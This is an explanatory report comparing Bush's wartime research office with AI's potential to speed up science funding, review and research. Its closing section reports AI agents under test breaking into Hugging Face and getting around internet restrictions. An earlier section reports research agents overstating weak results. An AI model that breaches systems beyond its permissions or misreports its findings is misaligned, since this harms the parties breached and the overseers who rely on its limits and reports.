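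The American Association of Scientific Workers, a group concerned with the social effects of science, supported him. It said that Bush's office had overlooked many chemists, biologists, medical researchers and earth scientists. This was partly true, at least for chemists, who had joined war research more slowly than physicists. Bush replied that urgency and secrecy limited how widely he could recruit. The much larger American Association for the Advancement of Science opposed the bill and called it the "regimentation" of science.

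Kilgore had identified a real problem, because scientists were scarcer than money and the country needed to avoid wasting them. But his remedy would probably have slowed research at first. A new agency would have had to find projects, supervisors and security clearances for thousands of people. The power to take patents would have ended the long negotiations with companies, but a company under compulsion might not have offered its best engineers. Giving more small contracts to overlooked universities would have been less disruptive.

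Bush urged both sides to turn to how science should be organised after the war, and Congress shelved the bill. In February 1945 Kilgore circulated a plan for a National Science Foundation, whose director and board the President would appoint. He wanted it to fund basic and applied research on social and economic problems, spread the money across regions and institutions, and keep the resulting patents publicly owned.

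In November 1944 Roosevelt sent Bush a letter asking how to apply the lessons of the war in peacetime. According to Gross and Sampat, Bush and other advisers had drafted the letter to counter Kilgore's proposals. Bush's reply, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, proposed a foundation, run largely by scientists, to support basic research by the best scientists. He did favour some geographic spread, since he wanted to build up weaker medical schools in regions without strong research.

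Truman insisted on choosing the director himself, and Congress argued over the competing plans until 1950. The National Science Foundation that Congress then created was close to Bush's idea but had a small budget. By then the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over many of the OSRD's remaining contracts. Most federal research money still went to a few places.

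### How civilian control weakened

Bush wanted a single civilian-led body to oversee weapons research after the war. In December 1945 he warned that it would be a catastrophe if this research became "an uncoordinated scramble between services". Yet by the beginning of 1946 the Army and Navy had taken over about a quarter of the programme the office was running at the end of the war. Two-thirds of that share went to the Navy.

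Owens argues in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* that Bush's own method helped cause this. Contracting gave the government quick access to laboratories it didn't own, but it also encouraged public and private bodies to make more and more arrangements with each other without central control. Once universities were used to federal contracts, for example, the Navy could pay them directly and didn't need a civilian office in between.

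In late 1944 the Secretaries of War and the Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a Research Board for National Security, with equal numbers of officers and civilians, to continue military research. Harold Smith, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, objected that a private academy should not direct weapons research. Roosevelt blocked the board's funds in March 1945. In December 1945 the Comptroller General ruled that officers could not sit on the board, and it closed in March 1946. Smith's concern about public accountability was reasonable, but stopping the board left the services freer to run research themselves.

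Bush also turned down a chance to keep civilians involved. In June 1945 Truman asked him to continue the OSRD until Congress created a permanent agency for military research. Bush refused because he had promised that the office would be temporary, and his volunteers had joined only for the war. Owens explains why the services could take over so easily, but decisions by Bush and the two presidents also left no strong civilian agency to stop them.

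In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush urged "caution in carrying over the methods which work in wartime" to peacetime. He mainly meant government control over what scientists studied, and wanted them to choose their own topics again. He still thought the government should coordinate some large projects, and credited such coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken. His warning did little for the people studied in medical research. According to *Research, Human*, many investigators continued to follow wartime rules for two decades after the war, disregarding consent in the name of fighting disease.

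## Would AI shorten the deciding, contracting and reviewing?

Bush's office saved some time by skipping checks that a peacetime agency has to make. AI might let an agency keep those checks and finish them faster, since much of the work of finding experts, judging proposals, drafting terms, passing on results and accounting for the money is reading and writing. AI would save a lot of time if the reading and writing cause the delay, but much less if the delay comes from waiting for a person to decide and take responsibility.

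### How long a funding decision takes now

The OSRD could review a project within a week. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950 after the argument between Bush and Kilgore, took an average of 6.49 months to decide on a proposal in fiscal year 2025, up from 5.60 months two years earlier, according to its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. NSF's target for 2026 and 2027 is six months.

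The comparison is unfair to NSF. Bush's office could manage a week, while the 6.49 months is an average across all of NSF's programmes. An NDRC section had planned the work and picked a contractor before the week began, whereas NSF has to compare proposals from people it did not approach. The CMR's medical proposals would be a closer match, but there are no figures for how long they took.

A reviewer can read a proposal in hours or days, so most of the six months probably goes on other things, such as finding reviewers, waiting for them to finish and collecting enough proposals to compare. Staff losses may have lengthened these delays. NSF's workforce has shrunk by more than 35 per cent, according to *National Science Board Convenes* (2026), a report from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies. NSF is also slow to replace people, taking an average of 123 days to hire someone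 in 2025.

NSF's most direct response was to cut the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and make panel meetings optional from 15 December 2025, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to take any time between two and six weeks. The last of three reviews arrives after 5 weeks on average, and the last of two after about 4.7, so dropping one saves only about two days. Having fewer reviewers to recruit probably helps NSF more. An AI review that arrives in a minute would save time only if it replaced one of the human reviews NSF waits for.

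Even an instant decision would shorten a project only modestly. A three-year project that first waits 6.49 months for a decision takes about 42.5 months in all. Removing the wait would make it 1.18 times as fast, by the same formula used for the OSRD's approvals. The gain would be smaller if the researchers had other useful work to do while they waited.

### The hours researchers spend on paperwork

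Researchers also lose time after they get the money. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and federal agencies that tries to simplify research administration, American researchers said that administrative requirements took up 44.3 per cent of their research time. More than 11,000 researchers answered that survey (Licitra, *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*). The figure was 42.3 per cent in two earlier surveys (Masucci, 2025, *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*). Masucci lists no survey after 2018, so these figures can't show whether AI has since reduced the load.

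Masucci estimates that paperwork takes researchers about 12 hours a week, which implies about 27 hours of research time in total and 15 hours left for the research itself. If AI halved the paperwork, researchers would have 21 hours, or 40 per cent more. That would add resources, but it would bring results forward mainly where the researcher's own time was holding the project up.

Halving the paperwork would be difficult because no single form causes most of it. The surveys found that the burden comes from many requirements set by different agencies and offices. It is heavier for projects with animal or human subjects and for those with several funders. AI could help by putting the same facts into each agency's format. The Partnership has already done some of this without AI, by building a shared system for researchers' CVs and writing standard agreements for passing money and data between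 universities.

Even if AI drafts a form faster, someone still has to check it. A researcher who wants to experiment on animals, for example, still needs a committee's approval. Removing a requirement saves time for both the person who writes the form and the person who reads it. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) offers 53 options for simplifying the rules. If AI makes forms easier to complete, agencies may also feel freer to add new ones. Masucci cites a 172 per cent increase between 2013 and 2023 in new or substantially changed rules affecting federally funded research, mostly before researchers had capable AI to help them comply.

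### Finding experts, writing terms and sharing results

A language model that could search publications might have drafted "the Bible", the NDRC's 1940 guide to laboratories, in an afternoon. The draft would have missed the unpublished work and spare equipment that universities described in their letters, but it could have saved the NDRC a few weeks at the start.

Finding the right expert is easier than getting that person to help. Machine-learning conferences already use software to match papers with reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of papers has grown so fast that the software often assigns them to people who are inexperienced or know little about the subject. NSF has trouble recruiting reviewers in small or fast-moving fields, and FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that NSF will start by revising its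 conflict-of-interest rules. In a small field, the people who understand a proposal are likely to be the applicant's colleagues or competitors. Bush had the same problem and solved it by letting scientists help to run programmes that paid their own employers.

AI could probably have drafted Linus Pauling's overdue contract in minutes, since most of it was standard clauses. But he was already working without the contract, so a faster draft would have spared him some trouble over supplies while speeding up the new oxygen meter little, if at all.

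Patents were a harder problem, because the companies understood the NDRC's first clause and still refused to sign it. A model could have compared each company's objections with the standard terms and suggested a compromise like the long form, which might have shortened the exchange of letters. But someone at the NDRC would still have had to give up the government's claim to own the inventions, and the company's managers would have had to accept the remaining risk.

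AI might have done more for the malaria programme's survey of compounds, where protecting companies' secrets slowed the sharing of results. Software could have checked a new compound against everything already tested and shown a laboratory only whether the test would be a repeat. The companies would have had to trust whoever ran the software, but could have revealed less to one another. Military secrecy would have been harder to get around, because a person had to judge what another NDRC division needed to know.

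### Can AI judge whether research is any good?

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could do open-ended research. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

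The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their credit unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways. The researchers plan to try newer models, which may do better.

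The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which did better than the agents did. Over dozens of rounds, one agent's AI self-review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Quick criticism therefore saved little time, because the agents failed to abandon an approach and start again when they should have.

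The test doesn't show that AI reviewers could replace a funding panel. Both papers were poor, so it's unclear whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one, and a funder mostly has to choose between proposals that are all respectable. The authors may also have been harsh, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions.

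Human panels are not very consistent, though. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS had two separate committees review some of the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. An AI reviewer could easily be more consistent than this. But it might consistently make the same mistake, as a single reviewer with James Conant's early doubts about uranium would have done, and a funder that used one model for every proposal would then reject the same kind of good idea each time.

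### What happened when software became cheap to write

Software companies record who wrote each change to a program, who checked it and when it went into use, and these records can show where work piles up. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews and then merges into the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

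| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, but some of that came from changes that affected the whole company. The researchers' preferred estimate of AI's own effect is a factor of 1.46. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about how much, because developers chose when to start using the tools. The gain was small at first and grew over months of use.

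The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. On these figures, the number of changes that got a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other changes of similar size. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes by itself.

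Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so the lighter review caused no obvious collapse in quality. But He and colleagues could not measure software failures or how hard the code would be to maintain. A company can also take risks with a pull request that a government could not take with most research, because an engineer can often reverse a faulty change the same day. Nobody can reverse the harm a drug trial has done to its subjects, and an agency that cancels a contract can't get back the months scientists have spent on it.

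Some open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes to the code, review even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests that people wrote with AI, and found that 79 per cent of the merged ones had received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Bush's committee, by contrast, relied on reputation to save time and gave the quickest approval to people it knew.

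### How much of the extra work reached users

More pull requests are useful only if they lead to better software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

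| Type of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because a release can contain any number of changes, so the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share of them had hardly any users. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not yet discovered them.

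Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the work that arrives from the stage before with human effort. How far extra work can make up for missing effort depends on the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra work is useless without extra effort. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with equal weights for the two inputs, a stage's output is:

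output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the amount of work arriving and *H* is human effort at that stage, and both start at 1. If AI doubles *A* while *H* stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Even if AI makes *A* unlimited, output rises by just 26 per cent. Doubling both doubles output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with an elasticity this low, extra reviewers soon become worth more than extra drafts.

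Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures for software may not apply to other fields, because AI is most advanced in programming. For now, AI would probably help less with a grant committee's work. But the human stages could still get shorter if AI systems produce work that needs less checking, or if people trust AI to do the checking.

### If everyone can write a proposal

AI makes proposals easier to write as well as to read, so the wait for a decision could grow longer if more are submitted. Suppose a panel can review ten proposals a week. If arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time a proposal spends with the panel, in weeks, is one divided by ten minus the number that arrive each week. That is half a week when eight arrive, one week when nine arrive, and two weeks when an average of nine and a half arrive. If twelve arrive each week, the backlog grows by two a week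 until applicants give up or the panel starts reading less carefully.

A panel near its limit can therefore slow down badly after a small increase in applications, and NSF already struggles to find reviewers in some fields. Conferences face the same pressure. Kirgis and colleagues expect the growing number of AI-written papers to worsen the problems of peer review. They also point out that a developer can easily generate many papers, submit them all and report only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a one in ten chance of getting past tired reviewers, someone who submits ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

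AI could screen out the worst proposals before a person sees them. AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' papers, which suggests that this could work, at least on weak submissions. But applicants could use the same kind of reviewer themselves and revise until their proposal passed. The revising would improve some plans, though some applicants would only learn which phrases get past the software.

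A clear and detailed plan would also become weaker evidence that someone competent had spent time on it. If anyone can produce one in an hour, a reviewer has to examine the method more closely or rely on the applicant's record, as the NDRC often did. Relying on the record is much faster, but it would bring back Kilgore's complaint that the money kept going to a few well-known institutions.

A flood of cheap proposals would have buried the CMR's reviewing committees long before it troubled the NDRC's sections, which wrote their own.

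## Would AI run into limits of authority, materials and testing?

Only some of the delays that Bush's office avoided came from reading and writing. It avoided others because Roosevelt backed it, because people accepted things in wartime that they would have refused in peacetime, and because military work took precedence over work for other customers. AI can't supply any of these. A program can draft an order giving a laboratory first claim on a factory's machine tools, but the factory doesn't have to obey unless an official with the legal authority signs it.

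AI could sometimes make that power less necessary. Software that searched many factories' stock records might have found the atomic project's seventy machine tools sooner, if the owners had been willing to share the records. AI might also suggest substitutes for scarce materials, such as the silver the project used instead of copper. It could do less about consent, because although a clearer explanation may help a patient decide whether to join a trial, the patient must still be free to refuse.

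### The rules Bush never faced

Since 1945 Congress and federal agencies have turned several of the safeguards that Bush's office skipped into law. Most have emergency exceptions.

| Rule | What it requires | Who can relax it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Drug law amendments of 1962 | Companies must prove that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe | The Food and Drug Administration, once the Health Secretary declares that an emergency justifies it |
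| National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970 | Agencies must study the environmental effects of major federal projects before approving them | The agency, usually after agreeing a substitute procedure with a White House council. Congress can also exempt a project |
| Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 | Agencies must normally let all qualified suppliers compete for a contract | The agency that is buying, if the need is urgent, usually for up to a year |
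| Federal human-subjects policy of 1991, known as the Common Rule | A board must review federally funded research on people, who must normally give informed consent | The head of the funding agency, for particular research, if the substitute procedure follows accepted ethical principles |

Contracting rules would probably be the smallest obstacle to a new OSRD. Agencies often pay for research through grants, which fall outside the procurement rules, and Congress has let the Energy Department and the Pentagon use flexible agreements called "other transactions". The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress must renew periodically, also gives the President a peacetime version of the wartime preference ratings.

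The rules on human subjects are harder to set aside. An agency head could speed up the review of a trial, but would struggle to defend experiments like the CMR's on psychiatric patients, because the ethical principles include respect for the subject's own choice.

AI could prepare the justification for any of these exceptions. It could also write much of an environmental study, though not the part that depends on watching a river or a bird population through the seasons. An official would still have to decide that the emergency was real and answer for the decision in court or before Congress.

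### Amodei's case for getting around the limits

One of the best-known arguments that AI could speed up science enormously is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields that can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

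He does not think such a system would remove every limit. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He points out that an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first but less over time, because AI could help to change them. It might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help to improve the clinical trial system.

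Amodei's best evidence is that scientists could have made some important discoveries much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Better thinking might have removed most of that delay. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

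The formula for the OSRD's approvals implies that a project can go ten times as fast only if the steps AI can't shorten take up no more than a tenth of its present length. Amodei accepts that human experiments often take years, so few drug projects are likely to meet that condition. He relies partly on running many projects at once, since most discoveries don't depend on one another. But if each project takes ten years, starting ten times as many produces nothing extra until the tenth year, so AI would have to shorten the individual projects as well.

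Amodei thinks AI could shorten clinical trials by producing more effective drugs, because trials are slow mainly when a drug barely works. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. The vaccines also had the kind of government backing that Bush had, since regulators used emergency powers and governments paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished.

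The economics blog post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts slower progress, arguing that human failings, institutions and laws are harder to get around than he thinks.

### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop that objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, an organisation adopting the product, and the product spreading through society, which they call diffusion. For example, a new language model is an invention, and a program that uses it to read X-rays is a product. One hospital may adopt the program in a month, but diffusion to most hospitals may require new job descriptions, insurance rules and laws. They argue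 that diffusion is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

The OSRD's experience supports them. Soldiers took far longer to trust the DUKW than General Motors had taken to build the first one, and the armies had to wait for permission to use the proximity fuze over land. A better design tool would not have shortened either delay.

Slow adoption doesn't limit everyone equally. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to change. A small research group that controls its own laboratory could presumably also adopt AI as quickly as its members liked. It would face the slower steps only when it needed a permit, patients or a manufacturer.

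The essay is mainly about whether governments should restrict AI companies, but part of its argument applies to emergency research powers. Kapoor and Narayanan think that accumulated veto points and procedures have made the American government slow, which tempts presidents to act alone. They warn that acting alone bypasses the processes that keep officials accountable, and they would rather repair ordinary policymaking. Bush chose to bypass it in 1940, with a war in Europe as his justification.

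Amodei and his critics disagree more about how fast the limits will loosen than about which limits exist. He is writing about a system more capable than any his critics could have observed when they wrote, so the slow spread of earlier AI products is only partial evidence against him.

### Can AI teach people to do laboratory work?

Bush's laboratories dealt with the shortage of specialists partly by retraining people from other fields. AI could help here as a tutor, and one randomised trial has tested something close to this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience were given eight weeks to complete biological tasks without human guidance. About half could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the others had only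 the internet. The researchers wanted to know whether AI might help novices acquire dangerous skills, so they chose tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI, so that comparison is very uncertain. The gap in success at growing cells was larger but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed each step for 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

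AI was better at giving step-by-step instructions than at some of the technical detail. For a task that involved assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI sent in their first requests for supplies sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because they could watch someone's hands.

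The trial provides little evidence of how much AI would help an experienced scientist like Werner Bachmann, the chemist who moved into explosives. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest current equivalent to Bush's office is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump ordered on 24 November 2025 to speed up American science with AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of the order, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It puts the Energy Secretary in charge of a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and calls for a list of at least twenty national problems to solve with the platform. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, runs the mission.

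Gil started with far more resources than Bush did, because the Department of Energy already owned national laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers. But he has less authority outside the department. The Energy Secretary controls only his own department's resources, and the President's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The order applies only within existing law and available funds, and it contains no exemption from the rules on contracts, human subjects or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an executive order cannot create new money or legal powers by itself.

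The order also handles some of the OSRD's contract problems as the OSRD did. It requires the department to write standard agreements for outside partners, settle who will own inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments, and vet the platform's users.

Within three weeks of the order, the department announced its first funding, $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). It published its list of 26 problems on 12 February 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*).

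Outsiders waited longer, until nearly eight months after the order. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), dated 22 July, names almost 300 projects. The NDRC took only eleven weeks to issue its first contracts, but the department held an open competition. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil called the competition the department's largest, about two and a half times the size of the next. By October the total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

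The sums in this table come from different budgets and may overlap, so they should not be added. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* and FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* are the sources for all of them except the $320 million.

| Money | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| First AI projects, December 2025 | $320 million | Announced |
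| Twelve larger second-phase projects, October 2026 | $159 million | Awarded |
| About fifteen federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Committed |
| Companies, in computing power, use of AI models and other help | $2.5 billion | Committed |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| Senate committee's draft ceiling for Genesis work in three offices, 2027 | $467.8 million | Not yet law |

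Gil told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding", and he wants Congress to write the mission into law. Bush had much less trouble getting money by the middle of the war, when Congress approved his whole request for 1944. It is also unclear how much of the Genesis money is new. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, some of the mission's gains will come at the expense of other research.

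The mission's official goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. A year is too short to judge that, but there are some early results. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, researchers used Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that generates and improves computer code, to make scientific programs run better on a supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, said work that could have taken months or even years took days, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. Experts still have to review and test the code before anyone uses it in research.

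This was a favourable case, because a computer can test a change to a program without waiting for cells to grow or a company to deliver parts. Many other projects have so far announced only aims, such as cutting parts of chip design from months to minutes. Gil also says preparing old scientific data for AI still takes a huge effort.

### Texas and the wait for electricity

AI depends on scarce materials, chiefly chips and the electricity to run them. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the state's power grid and stopped new approvals until the audit was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), then delayed its first joint review of large connection requests.

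The queue had reached an estimated 474 gigawatts, roughly the output of several hundred large nuclear reactors (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Developers probably don't expect to build all of it, and may have asked for more than they needed to keep their place in the queue, much as wartime buyers inflated their preference ratings.

AI could have quickly read the audit replies, which ERCOT had received from about 430 of 465 projects (93 per cent) by 5 November. But ERCOT had to wait for companies to send them, and much of the argument was about water, pollution and electricity bills, on which residents and developers want different things. The War Production Board could make other customers wait because the country was at war. In Texas, voters replaced Abbott on 3 November with Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused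 until the legislature passed new laws.

In September, Abbott had also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. When campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through, the regulator shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, so that staff would look at each application. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the regulator resumed normal reviews in November, before ERCOT published its findings. One of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. ERCOT planned to report on 10 December, and Hinojosa takes office in January, so developers may soon face another pause.

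How much computing the pause delayed depends on what else the projects were waiting for. Each month spent waiting for power delays a finished data centre with its chips installed by a month, but may not delay one whose chips will not arrive for a year.

### When AI companies stop their own work

AI companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026 because they could not control their systems well enough. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after another agent got around its internet restrictions,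 and said it would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards.

That month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to host outside evaluators and for coordination on how fast the industry moves. These proposals are consistent with his 2024 essay, which assumed that a well-designed AI would respect laws and avoid harming people. But they add a limit that he does not want AI to get around, because the companies need time to find out whether their systems are safe.

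These pauses were short compared with a drug trial, and scientists could keep using the models already on sale. Such pauses matter more to a programme whose plans depend on the next model. Companies are providing part of their $2.5 billion for the Genesis Mission as access to AI models, so Gil's scientists may have to wait when a supplier decides a new model is not safe to release.
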